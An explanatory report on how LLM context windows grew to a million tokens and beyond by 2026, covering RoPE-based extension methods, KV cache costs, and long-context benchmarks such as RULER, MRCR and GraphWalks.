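# How longer context windows and many-shot in-context learning change what a language model can do

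## What is a context window, and how large has it become?

A context window is the largest number of tokens a language model can process at once, including both the text it reads and the text it writes. (A token is a short piece of text, averaging about three quarters of an English word.) Apart from what it learned in training, a model can use only what fits in this window. In 2020 the window held a few pages. At the end of 2026 most leading models have a window of about a million tokens, enough for several novels, and a few small companies offer four or ten million. People who build on these models and people who assess their safety care how much a longer window alone adds to what a model can do.

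### The basic terms

A token can be a single character, a whole word, or part of a long word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. Pieces of images and video also count as tokens (Gartenberg, 2024, *What is a long context window?*), so a context window can hold images and video as well as text.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. A large model has many billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. To change them, a developer has to train the model further, for example by fine-tuning it for one task.

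Most current models use attention to relate the tokens in the window to one another. For each token, the model computes how relevant other tokens are to it and draws information from them in proportion. In the standard design, doubling the number of tokens quadruples this computation, as Dotson (2026) notes in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*.

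In-context learning means doing a task from examples or explanations in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Suppose a company wants a model to sort customers' letters by department. It can paste in letters that its staff have already sorted, each followed by the right department, and put the new letter at the end, and the model continues the pattern by naming a department. Each worked example is called a shot, and the size of the context window limits how many shots fit. At 200 tokens a letter, a window of 4,096 tokens has room for about 20 shots, and a window of a million tokens has room for 5,000. Researchers call the method many-shot in-context learning when the prompt contains hundreds or thousands of shots.

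An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It writes a command, for instance to search a folder or test some code. A program runs the command and adds the result to the prompt, which the model reads before writing the next command. The record of these steps, called the agent's trajectory, grows with every turn, so a long job can fill a context window that no single document would fill.

### What a million tokens holds

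Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, counts about 75,000 words, or 100,000 tokens, in the first Harry Potter book. At that length, a million tokens hold ten copies. The programmer Simon Willison, in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, estimates that a million tokens hold around seven novels, and the blogger Martin Alderson estimates four or five, or 1,000 to 2,000 ordinary pages. The estimates differ mostly because the writers assume novels of different lengths.

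In August 2024, the company Magic announced an experimental model with a context window of 100 million tokens. Magic equated this with about 10 million lines of code, or ten tokens per line, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024). The table uses this rate for code and three quarters of a word per token for text.

| Window (tokens) | English words | Novels of 75,000 words | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
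| 4,096 | 3,000 | a short chapter | 400 |
| 200,000 | 150,000 | 2 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 7.5 million | 100 | 1 million |

Screenshots fill a context window much faster than text does. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a person reads and thinks 100,000 tokens' worth of words in a working day, so a million tokens could hold ten such days as text. For an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, Epoch AI assumes two screenshots a second at 250 tokens each. At that rate, a million tokens last about half an hour and ten million last about six hours.

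### From a few pages to a million tokens

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a window of a few thousand tokens. Its successor, GPT-3.5, had 4,096, according to Alderson. Willison quotes Steven Johnson, who helped build Google's research tool NotebookLM, as recalling that his team could fit about 1,500 words into the window in the summer of 2022.

Anthropic made the large increases of 2023, extending the context window of its Claude models to 100,000 tokens and then, with Claude 2.1, to 200,000, or about 500 pages. At that point, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro accepted only 30,720 tokens of input and wrote at most 2,048.

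On 15 February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5. It planned a context window of 128,000 tokens for the general release and a million for a limited preview, and it described research tests with ten million. According to Epoch AI, Google held back the ten-million version because of its cost. By late March, developers were getting access to Gemini 1.5 Pro with 1,048,576 tokens of input (2^20, often rounded to "a million"), 34 times the input of Gemini 1.0 Pro. In November 2024, Johnson put NotebookLM's capacity at 1.5 million words, a thousand times what he remembered from 2022.

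Other developers caught up during 2025. Willison's posts record the steps:

- In January Alibaba's Qwen team released two small open models that took a million tokens, where the Qwen 2.5 series had previously stopped at 128,000.
- In April Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with a million tokens and Llama 4 Scout with a claimed ten million, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with 1,047,576 tokens of input.
- In August Anthropic offered a million tokens on Claude Sonnet 4, five times the earlier limit.

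In March 2026 Anthropic made the million-token window generally available on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and charged no premium for long prompts.

The strongest public models of late 2026 still have windows of that size. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the same three numbers for that model, released on 17 November, citing OpenAI's own pages. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a million tokens for the model of that name, released on 1 September. The figure for Fable 5.2, from November, is second-hand. EconoTimes reported in *NEAR AI Catalog Entry Gives Claude Fable 5.2 a One-Million-Token Context Window* (2026) that the cloud company NEAR AI lists the model with a million tokens in its catalogue.

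Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google's developer guide, *Long context*, describes a million tokens as standard for Gemini models in general, and the website AI Toolbox lists 1,048,576 for each of the four Gemini 4 models. The Chinese news site DoNews reports that Argon's input, reasoning and answer all share one window (杨, 2026, *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*). A model that reasons at length therefore has less room for documents.

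Chinese developers have also settled on context windows of a million tokens. MiniMax's flagship model, M4, has one (TechNode, *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support*, 2026), and so does Qwen4-35B-A3B, a small model that Alibaba opened to the public in the same week.

The larger windows come from start-ups. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) presents a model with a window of four million tokens, which went on sale on 2 December. The company had offered 12 million on an earlier model in May, but its chief executive told Dotson that he wanted customers to get used to four million before the company enlarged Savant's window. Mirendil (2026) says its model Fern accepts up to ten million tokens, which it estimates is enough for days of an agent's work. Refiant launched Protea, a model with a ten-million-token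 window, in July, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026). These are all the companies' own figures for how much text the models accept. The effective context length, the input length up to which a model still does a given task well, is often shorter.

### Whether the growth has continued

Leading models' context windows grew from tens of thousands of tokens to a million by the middle of 2025, and they have stayed at a million since. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year, which fits the earlier period. At that rate, leading models would have reached 30 million tokens by the middle of 2026 and more than 100 million by December. The largest available windows have hardly grown either, since Meta was already claiming ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025.

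Technical limits alone probably don't explain the stall, since Google was testing ten million tokens in early 2024. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) points out that Google also advertised two million as "coming soon" for Gemini 2.5 Pro and then stayed at one million. Cost is one plausible reason, and weak demand may be another. Subquadratic's chief executive told Dotson that the businesses his company has worked with typically keep to between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, even on models that accept a million. He sells long windows and has an interest in saying that customers don't fully use his competitors' windows, but his remark is consistent with four of the best-known developers having stopped at the same limit.

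Access to million-token windows spread after 2025. They went from a preview for selected customers to the standard setting on both expensive and cheap models. So the window available to most users has grown over the past two years, even though the largest advertised size has stayed flat.

### Three ways a usable context can grow

A model's advertised context window depends partly on the model and partly on whoever runs it. A provider can raise a limit without changing the weights. An engineer can rescale positions, which means adjusting the numbers that encode each token's place in the text so that a longer text stays within the range used in training. A developer can also train the model further on longer texts, which changes the weights.

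Lifting the limit makes it harder to know what a model can do. Further training produces new weights, which developers usually give a new name and test again. When a provider lifts the limit, the model keeps its name, even though it may be able to take in, say, five times as much text as when people tested it a month earlier.

Claude 3 is the clearest example, because Anthropic itself described the gap. It announced the three Claude 3 models in March 2024 with a window of 200,000 tokens. The same announcement, which Willison quotes, described all three as "capable of accepting inputs exceeding 1 million tokens" and said Anthropic might offer the longer window to selected customers. Most users, and any outside tester with an ordinary account, could try only a fifth or less of what the models would accept.

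Claude Sonnet 4 was already on sale with a 200,000-token context window when Anthropic offered some customers a million-token window on 12 August 2025. To turn it on, they had to add the header "context-1m-2025-08-07", a short line of text that sets an option, to each request. At first only customers who had bought at least $400 of credit could use it, and input cost twice as much per token once a prompt passed 200,000 tokens. Anthropic presented the change as a longer window on the model it already sold, which is the natural reading, although a header could in principle send a request to a different set of weights. Later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both from 2026, have a million-token window by default and don't need a header to turn it on.

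These limits also differ between products at any given time. In the Gemini app, according to AI Toolbox, users without a paid plan get 32,000 tokens, subscribers to the cheapest paid plan get 128,000, and subscribers to the higher plans get a million. Android Authority criticised Google for not making clear that the context window in the chat could be smaller than the model's own. Some users had noticed that AI Studio, Google's site for developers, gave them the full window.

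People who run a model on their own computer can be limited to a much smaller context window than the model supports without knowing it. In January 2025 Willison ran one of the million-token Qwen models on his Mac and asked it to describe a software project from its Python files, about 63,000 tokens in total. The model seemed to describe only the last file. The usage report showed that it had received just 2,048 tokens, because Ollama, the program he was using to run it, cut longer prompts to that length by default. When he raised the setting to 80,000, the computer began to run out of memory.

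## How is a model made to read more than it was first trained to read?

Developers do most of a model's training on fairly short texts, because long ones take more computation and good long documents are scarce. Late in training, they rescale the model's position encodings and continue on longer texts, which can make the context window eight times longer, and sometimes hundreds of times. Some extensions need only the rescaling, so anyone who runs an open model can lengthen its window by changing a few settings. However, using the longer window takes a lot of computation and memory, because both grow with the input.

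### How a model encodes position

Attention starts by turning each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies one token's query by an earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the results to get an attention score. The higher the score, the more the later token draws on the earlier token's value. Each layer does this many times in parallel, and each copy is called an attention head.

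The score by itself doesn't depend on how far apart the two tokens are. Most current models add this information with rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE splits the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle that grows with the token's position:

angle = m × b^(−2j/d)

Here m is the token's position, j is the number of the pair (starting from 0), d is how many numbers the query or key contains, and b is a constant called the base, which was 10,000 in the original design. The angle is in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). Only the difference between the query's rotation and the key's affects the score, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens, wherever they stand in the text.

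Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, had a window of 4,096 tokens. Its queries and keys each contain 128 numbers, grouped into 64 pairs. The fastest pair turns by 57 degrees with every token and makes 652 full turns in 4,096 tokens. The slowest turns by less than a hundredth of a degree per token and covers only 27 degrees over the whole window. The pairs work a bit like the hands of a clock, with the fast ones distinguishing neighbouring tokens and the slow ones distinguishing tokens thousands of places apart.

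### Why positions beyond the training length fail

If Llama 2 reads 32,768 tokens with no change to its settings, the slowest pair reaches 217 degrees, compared with at most 27 in training. By the formula, 46 of the 64 pairs complete at least one full turn within the training length of 4,096 tokens, so training already covered all of their angles. The other 18 reach angles that did not occur in training.

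A model's predictions get much worse when it reads texts longer than those it was trained on. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested the first LLaMA models, which Meta had trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. They measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token. A model with a perplexity of 7 is about as unsure as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The smallest LLaMA's perplexity on books was 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and more than 1,000 at 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model's.

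Past its training length, a model loses track of nearby text as well as distant text. Chen and colleagues note that a model trained to 2,048 tokens can't answer a question at position 3,000 even if the answer is at position 2,900. Their explanation is that the attention score is a sum of waves, one for each pair of dimensions, and training keeps that sum within bounds only at the distances it covers. When they fitted such a sum to random points between −1 and 1 over a range of 2,048 tokens, it passed 8,000 outside that range. A distant token with a score that high takes nearly all the attention away from the nearby tokens that hold the answer.

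### Fitting more positions into the trained range

Chen and colleagues proposed position interpolation, which divides every position by the extension factor. Going from 4,096 tokens to 32,768 is a factor of 8, so token 32,000 gets position 4,000 and token 4,001 gets position 500.125. RoPE can rotate by fractions of a step as well as whole steps, and no pair goes beyond the angles it reached in training. They also proved that the upper bound on scores between two trained positions is about 600 times smaller than the bound at untrained distances.

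Position interpolation extended the smallest LLaMA's context window to 32,768 tokens with 1,000 steps of further training. At that length, the model's perplexity on books was 6.8, better than the original model's at 2,048 tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on long texts, with the positions unchanged, raised the effective context length only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens after 10,000 steps.

Position interpolation crowds neighbouring tokens together, which makes it harder for the model to tell which of two adjacent tokens comes first. In the eightfold example, the fastest pair turns by 7 degrees per token instead of 57. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) report in *YaRN* that models extended this way began to degrade at a factor of about 8, even after fine-tuning.

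A developer who posts as bloc97 suggested raising the base b instead. For an eightfold extension with 64 pairs, the base goes from 10,000 to about 82,700. This leaves the fastest pair unchanged, slows the slowest by a factor of exactly eight, and slows the others by amounts in between. A few pairs still rotate slightly past the angles they reached in training.

YaRN adjusts each pair's speed according to how many turns the pair makes within the original window. A pair that makes more than 32 turns keeps its speed, because training covered all of its angles many times and the model uses it to tell neighbouring tokens apart. A pair that makes less than one turn slows by the full extension factor, and pairs in between get a blend of the two treatments. In Llama 2, with an extension factor of eight, 21 pairs keep their speed, 18 slow by the full factor, and 25 get a blend. Peng and colleagues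 chose the limits of 1 and 32 by experiment on Llama models, and say that other models may need different ones.

YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by a constant, about 1.46 for an eightfold extension. This concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens, which helps because a longer text spreads attention over many more tokens. The table shows how far three of the 64 pairs turn in the example.

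| | Fastest pair | Middle pair | Slowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens, as trained | 652 turns | 6.5 turns | 0.075 turns |
| 32,768 tokens, no change | 5,215 | 52 | 0.60 |
| 32,768, position interpolation | 652 | 6.5 | 0.075 |
| 32,768, raised base | 5,215 | 18 | 0.075 |
| 32,768, YaRN | 5,215 | 15 | 0.075 |

*LongRoPE* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced these rules with a search. The search starts from the settings that the older methods would give, randomly changes the factor for each pair, and keeps the versions with the lowest perplexity on long texts. It also tests whether to leave the first few tokens unscaled, since models tend to give them a lot of attention. The factors it found extended Llama 2's context window from 4,096 tokens to 32,768 with no further training.

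The researchers then fine-tuned the model at 256,000 tokens and ran the search again, which extended the window another eightfold to 2,048,000 tokens. The model had never trained on a text longer than 256,000 tokens. They ran a third search to find separate factors for short inputs and recover some of the quality lost there in the extension.

### What works without training

Position interpolation needs further training to extend the context by more than a small factor. Peng and colleagues extended the smallest LLaMA eightfold, from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, without further training, and measured perplexity on mathematical texts. At the full length, position interpolation and the raised base both gave a perplexity above 10, while YaRN gave 3.3. The unmodified model's perplexity was 4.1 at 2,048 tokens.

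Ding and colleagues got a much less favourable result for YaRN, which shows that a settings change can be enough for one kind of text and fail on another. When they extended Llama 2 fourfold without training, YaRN again did well on mathematical texts, but its perplexity on books was 88. Their own method scored 11 on the same books, still clearly worse than its 9.4 for a twofold extension.

A better scaling rule mainly gives fine-tuning a better starting point, because fine-tuning removes most of the difference between the methods. When Ding and colleagues extended Llama 2 to 64,000 tokens, position interpolation scored 72.5 on mathematical texts before fine-tuning, YaRN 4.2 and LongRoPE 3.2 (lower is better). After fine-tuning, all three scored between 2.3 and 2.5.

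A model extended without further training can also keep its original performance on short texts. Peng and colleagues describe a variant that recalculates the extension factor as the text grows, so the factor stays at 1 until the text passes the original window. With this variant and no further training, LLaMA kept its original score at 2,048 tokens and scored 3.5 at 32,768.

There may be a limit to what any rescaling of RoPE can do. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, analyse a conflict between the fast and slow pairs. If the fast pairs dominate an attention score, a change in distance alone can make an irrelevant token score higher than a relevant one. If the slow pairs dominate, moving a token by one place hardly changes its score. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a given attention score can't avoid both problems beyond some length.

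Their proof covers single attention heads, but a model has many, which can specialise. Performance can also improve within the limit. By adjusting only the fast pairs, with no training, they raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on the small model Qwen3-8B and up to 25 on Llama 3.1 8B, though these were the best gains among many tasks. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) notes that some developers leave RoPE out of selected layers.

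### How much training a longer window takes

In the early papers, extending a model's context window appeared to take very little compute. Peng and colleagues extended the window of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (weights) from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens by training it on about 1.7 billion tokens. This took 256 GPU-hours, or under 11 days on a single GPU.

Companies that extend their own models use much more. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes an extension from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the same eightfold increase as in the example above. The developers raised the base from 50,000 to 1,000,000 and used about 9% of all training steps for this phase. Half of the data was still shorter than 4,096 tokens. Training ran 40% slower than before.

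In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues at Tencent (2026) followed an 80-billion-parameter model as its context window was extended from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The model stopped improving only after training on more than 150 billion tokens, roughly 90 times as many as Peng and colleagues had used for a much larger extension of a much smaller model.

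The difference comes partly from how researchers decide that training is finished. Liang and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model to repeat it. The model was nearly perfect at this after 20 billion tokens, but the probability it gave to the right answer kept rising until 150 billion, and its score on harder questions about long texts rose from 69 to 79 over the first 100 billion. The papers from 2023 and 2024 relied heavily on perplexity and finding a hidden number, so they probably understate how much training a model needs to use a long text well.

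### What a long input costs to process

When a model reads a prompt, each attention head compares every token with all the tokens before it. For 4,096 tokens, that is about 8 million comparisons. A text eight times as long, at 32,768 tokens, takes 64 times as many, or 537 million, and a million tokens take 500 billion. The rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to the length, so attention takes up a growing share of the total as the text gets longer.

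Long inputs also take up memory. Once a model has processed a token, the token's keys and values no longer change, so the program that runs the model stores them for reuse in what is called the KV cache. Without it, the program would have to process the whole text again for every new token the model writes.

Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model that Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers. In each layer it stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each consisting of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

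2 (key and value) × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes, or about 0.5 MB per token

The cache takes up about 100,000 times as much memory as the text. The next table compares the cache's size with the 80 GB of memory on an H100, a GPU that many companies use to run large models.

| Tokens in context | KV cache | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 66 GB | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 516 GB | 7 |
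| 100,000,000 | 52 TB | 645 |

Llama 3.1's window is 128,000 tokens, so the two larger rows show what the same design would need with a longer window. At a million tokens, the cache for one user would be almost two thirds the size of the model's weights. Magic did the last calculation in the 2024 statement that Willison reproduced, and got 638 H100s per user.

The cache slows writing as well as reading. For every new token, the GPU must reread the stored keys and values, and users with large caches leave less room for others on the same machine. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA measured the effect on three open models in *You don't need long context*. They ran each model on H100s, sent it requests with lengths spread evenly up to a set limit, and recorded the maximum tokens generated per second. At a rental price of $3.85 per GPU-hour, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens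 to 256,000 multiplied the average cost of a generated token by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, by 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and by 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next. The average request was about half as long as the limit, so the last tokens in a full window would cost more than these averages.

Customers often don't see this, because providers tend to charge the same price per token however long the context is. One exception is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which *LongCapHarness* (2026) lists prices that apply only to requests of up to 272,000 input tokens.

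### How developers reduce the cost

A common way to shrink the KV cache is to let several attention heads share the same keys and values. Each layer of Llama 3.1 405B has 128 attention heads but only 8 sets of keys and values. Without sharing, the model's cache would be 16 times larger, at about 8 MB per token.

Another method is to let most layers see only nearby text. In Gemma 4 31B, a small open model from Google, some layers reach back just 1,024 tokens, so they don't need to keep anything older. Other layers connect distant parts of the text. Qwen 3 Coder Next uses full attention in only one layer out of four, and the other layers compress the earlier text into a store of fixed size. The model nevertheless had the steepest cost increase of the three that Belcak and colleagues measured, probably because it uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, so everything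 except attention takes very little compute.

Sparse attention lets a model use distant text while comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. Choosing those tokens is difficult because, if the model has to check every earlier token to decide which ones matter, the number of checks still grows with the square of the length. Subquadratic says that its method makes the selection in time proportional to the length. By its own figures, an attention layer does 23 times less computation than ordinary attention when it reads 128,000 tokens, and 575 times less at 4 million. Its Savant model takes 10 seconds to start answering a prompt of a million tokens and 45 seconds for 4 million. That is about 4.4 times as long for four times the text, whereas purely quadratic computation would take 16 times as long. Sparse attention doesn't necessarily save memory, though, because any token that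 the model may still select has to stay in the cache.

Prompt caching saves computation when many requests begin with the same text. The provider keeps the KV cache from the first request and loads it for later ones, so the model only has to process the new text. The shared text has to be identical from the first token on, because a change near the start would affect the keys and values of everything after it.

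*LongCapHarness* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's prices as $4 per million tokens of ordinary input and $0.40 per million tokens of cached input. Suppose a company asks 50 questions about a codebase of 200,000 tokens. Reading the code afresh each time costs $40. With caching, the first reading costs 80 cents and each later one 8 cents, for a total of $4.72. Caching also saves money for agents, because each step sends the whole trajectory again with a little added at the end. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) likewise reports that cached text cost 10% of the ordinary price in its agents' runs.

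*Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that the cost of a request hardly depended on its length when the prompt was cached, but grew almost in proportion to length without caching. Belcak and colleagues also used cached prompts, but found that long contexts made each generated token several times as expensive. Both results can hold because the experiments were set up differently. The first ran a very small model on a laptop GPU, with at most four requests at a time and 64,000 tokens of context, and left out the cost of keeping the cache in memory. Belcak and colleagues filled large servers to capacity, where that memory limits how many customers each machine can serve. Caching removes most of the cost of reading a long text again, but the model still has to read from the cache for every token it generates.

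### What a longer window can cost in quality

Some of these savings make a model harder to extend. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a collection they call OlmPool, on the same data. They then gave each model the same extension to 64,000 tokens. The models differed in four design choices, all of which leading open models have used:

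- Sharing keys and values between attention heads.
- Limiting most layers to nearby text.
- Training first on texts of 4,096 tokens, where the alternative was 8,192.
- Rescaling queries and keys to a standard size, which makes training more stable.

Most of these choices did little harm alone but a lot together. Rescaling queries and keys did the most harm alone. Limiting most layers to nearby text lowered scores on a test of long inputs by about 1 point in a model that didn't share keys and values, and by 9 points on average in models that did. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, scores on this test ranged from 56.4 for the best design to 29.9 for the worst, a drop of 47%.

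A developer could easily miss this, because the models performed almost identically on short texts before the extension, and those scores were a poor guide to how each model would do on long ones. More training didn't repair the damage. After 50 billion tokens of extension training, the worst design still scored below where the Llama 3 design had been after 1 billion. Bertsch and colleagues extended most of their models early, after 140 billion tokens of initial training. When they trained two of the designs for longer, one of them up to 2 trillion tokens by their account, the gap between them remained.

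Training on long texts may also change what a model learns. A model can predict the next word of a book from facts stored in its weights or from facts mentioned earlier in the book. If long contexts keep supplying the facts, storing them improves its predictions less. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, tested this idea by training models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of books, changing only the length of the context window.

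As the window grew longer, performance first improved and then fell. It peaked at a window of around 2,048 tokens on a set of language-understanding tests and on multiple-choice questions that the models had to answer from memory, and at around 8,192 tokens for predicting text. The pattern held at all four model sizes. Lack of computation doesn't explain the decline, since the models with longer windows used more computation.

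These results may not carry over to large commercial models. The largest model in the experiment was very small by current standards, and all of the text came from one collection of books. The tests used short questions, which may have favoured models trained with short windows, and Uzunoglu and colleagues found some evidence that they did. They also kept the window the same throughout training, while developers usually lengthen it only near the end. They do point to a similar pattern in released models, where the long-window versions of Phi-3 and OLMo 3 scored lower on ordinary tests than the short-window versions.

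Their fine-tuning experiment used larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and kept the amount of text constant. Each training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were about the question's subject. Models that trained with more relevant documents did better on test questions that came with helpful documents, but they did worse on questions without them and were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer.

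The researchers then repeated the training with relevant documents but updated only some of the weights. Updating only the attention layers made the models rely more on the documents, both helpful and misleading ones. When they updated only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge, the models did better without documents and were harder to mislead.

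## How much of a long context can a model use?

Current models can find a single planted sentence almost anywhere in a very long text. They do worse when they have to combine facts from different places, and the gap widens as the text gets longer. A model's effective context length therefore depends on the task. A model that can reliably look up a fact at a million tokens can be much less reliable at following a chain of connections at that length.

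### Finding one planted sentence

The simplest test is the needle in a haystack. Chroma, a search database company, describes it as placing a known sentence (the needle) in a long document of unrelated text (the haystack) and asking the model to retrieve it.

Early long-context models often failed to use information in their prompts. Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that models answered best when the relevant document was near the start or end of the prompt, and worst when it was in the middle. Claude 2.1, from 2023, scored 27% on Anthropic's questions about a single sentence buried in a long text. According to Willison, Anthropic raised this to 98% by starting the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context". The weights were the same, so the model must already have been able to find most of these sentences. A poorly worded prompt can make a model look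 much worse at using its context than it is.

Models soon got close to perfect scores on the needle-in-a-haystack test. In *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, the blogger nrehiew explains that the test is easy because the needle is unrelated to the text around it and the question repeats the needle's words. The model only has to match a phrase and copy what follows, so a perfect score shows little more than that it can reach every part of its window.

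### Harder tests

RULER, from 2024, keeps the planted sentences but adds harder tasks. Mai and Attia, in *HELM Long Context*, count 13 tasks in four groups: retrieval, tracing a chain of links, aggregation over the whole text, and question answering. In the multi-key version of retrieval, the tester plants many sentences of the same form, each giving a number for a different name, and asks for one of the numbers. In the multi-hop questions, the answer depends on two passages. An invented example:

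- Page 40: "Anna Reuter designed the Lindholm Bridge."
- Page 900: "Anna Reuter grew up in Tarnow."
- Question: "In which town did the designer of the Lindholm Bridge grow up?"

The second passage doesn't mention the bridge, so the model can't find that passage from the question alone. It needs the name from the first passage.

OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) uses a long invented conversation in which a user asks for short pieces of writing and repeats some requests, so that several pieces are nearly identical. The model then has to reproduce one of them, such as the second poem about tapirs, with a given string of random characters in front. A reply without the string scores zero. Any other reply is scored by how closely it matches the right text, so an imperfect copy can get partial credit. On a similar test of his own, nrehiew found that even the best models scored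 about 6% lower when he counted only exact copies.

NoLiMa removes the words that a question shares with the sentence needed to answer it. In an invented example, the sentence "Every morning Omar walks his dog past the Sagrada Família" is inserted into a novel, and the model must say which character has been to Barcelona. Because the word "Barcelona" appears nowhere in the text, the model has to connect the church with the city, without knowing in advance which of thousands of sentences is relevant.

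AbsenceBench gives a model a text and a copy with parts removed, and the model has to list what is missing. In scores Willison reproduced in June 2025, the best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, got 95% on sequences of numbers and 87% on poems, but only 31% on code changes. The best score on code was 40%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models are old now, but the inputs were short, at most 1,000 lines of poetry or 200 changed lines of code. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, who built the test, suggest that attention is poorly suited to it because a model can't attend to a gap the way it attends to text that is present.

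LongBench v2 is closer to ordinary work and has multiple-choice questions about long documents, code repositories, tables and dialogues. Other researchers tested memory with conversations of up to 10 million tokens and found in late 2025 that models with million-token windows got worse at answering questions as the conversations got longer.

Good long test material is hard to find, and most test makers pad a short task with irrelevant text. The short task is often one that models solved years ago. RULER, for instance, takes some of its questions from a reading test published in 2018. When a test is built on published novels, a model may already know the plot from training. Mai and Attia note that ∞Bench, a set of tests averaging about 200,000 tokens, deals with this by replacing the names of the main characters.

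### Effective length on a more realistic task

nrehiew built LongCodeEdit as a harder test. He joined many short Python functions into one long file, put subtle bugs in one of them, and asked models to find and repair it. All the functions look alike, and the model has to understand each one to know whether it works. He defined effective context length as the longest input at which a model's score stayed high and stable.

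Among the models tested, all from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had effective lengths of at least 128,000 tokens, the longest input in the test. Claude Sonnet 4's was between 64,000 and 128,000. Grok 4 Fast's was between 32,000 and 64,000, at most about 3% of its two-million-token window. Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 stayed below 32,000. These boundaries are rough because each length had only 20 problems, so a single answer moved a score by five percentage points. The large differences between models are more reliable.

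### Scores at a million tokens

In June 2026 Anthropic published GraphWalks results at 256,000 and a million tokens for Claude Mythos 5, the version of Claude Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's GraphWalks test fills the window with a list of links between points whose names are random strings, so the model can't recall the answers from training. In the easier task, the model lists every point that links directly to a given one. In the harder task, it lists every point exactly a given number of links from a starting point. The F1 score in the table penalises both missed points and wrong ones, and 100 is perfect.

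| Task and input length | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct links, 256,000 tokens | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Direct links, 1 million | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Several links away, 256,000 | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Several links away, 1 million | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

Every model lost accuracy between 256,000 and a million tokens, but Mythos 5 lost only 2.5 points on the easier task (direct links) and nearly 12 on the harder one (longer chains). If a user needs a score of at least 90, Mythos 5's effective length is a million tokens for direct links and somewhere between 256,000 and a million for longer chains. On direct links, Opus 4.8 scores almost as well as Mythos 5 at 256,000 tokens but 14 points lower at a million, so a test at the shorter length would have missed most of the difference.

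The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less exact because Anthropic took that model's scores from OpenAI's announcement, whereas for its own models it corrected a scoring flaw and clarified the wording of the harder task. The drop within each column doesn't depend on this.

Anthropic has since switched to ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. It is the only test in the long-context sections of the July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) and Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6%, against 86.3% for Fable 5, in runs that varied in length up to the full million tokens. Anthropic uses ProgramBench because it resembles real work more than GraphWalks does. But it gives one score for all lengths and depends heavily on programming skill, so it can't show where in the window a model starts to fail.

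### Fern and Savant

Fern 0.1's score at its full window of ten million tokens depends heavily on the test. Its maker reports 100% on single retrieval, 90% on multi-key retrieval and 45% on multi-hop questions. *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026) reports that the company used RULER as a basic check and will publish fuller long-context results later.

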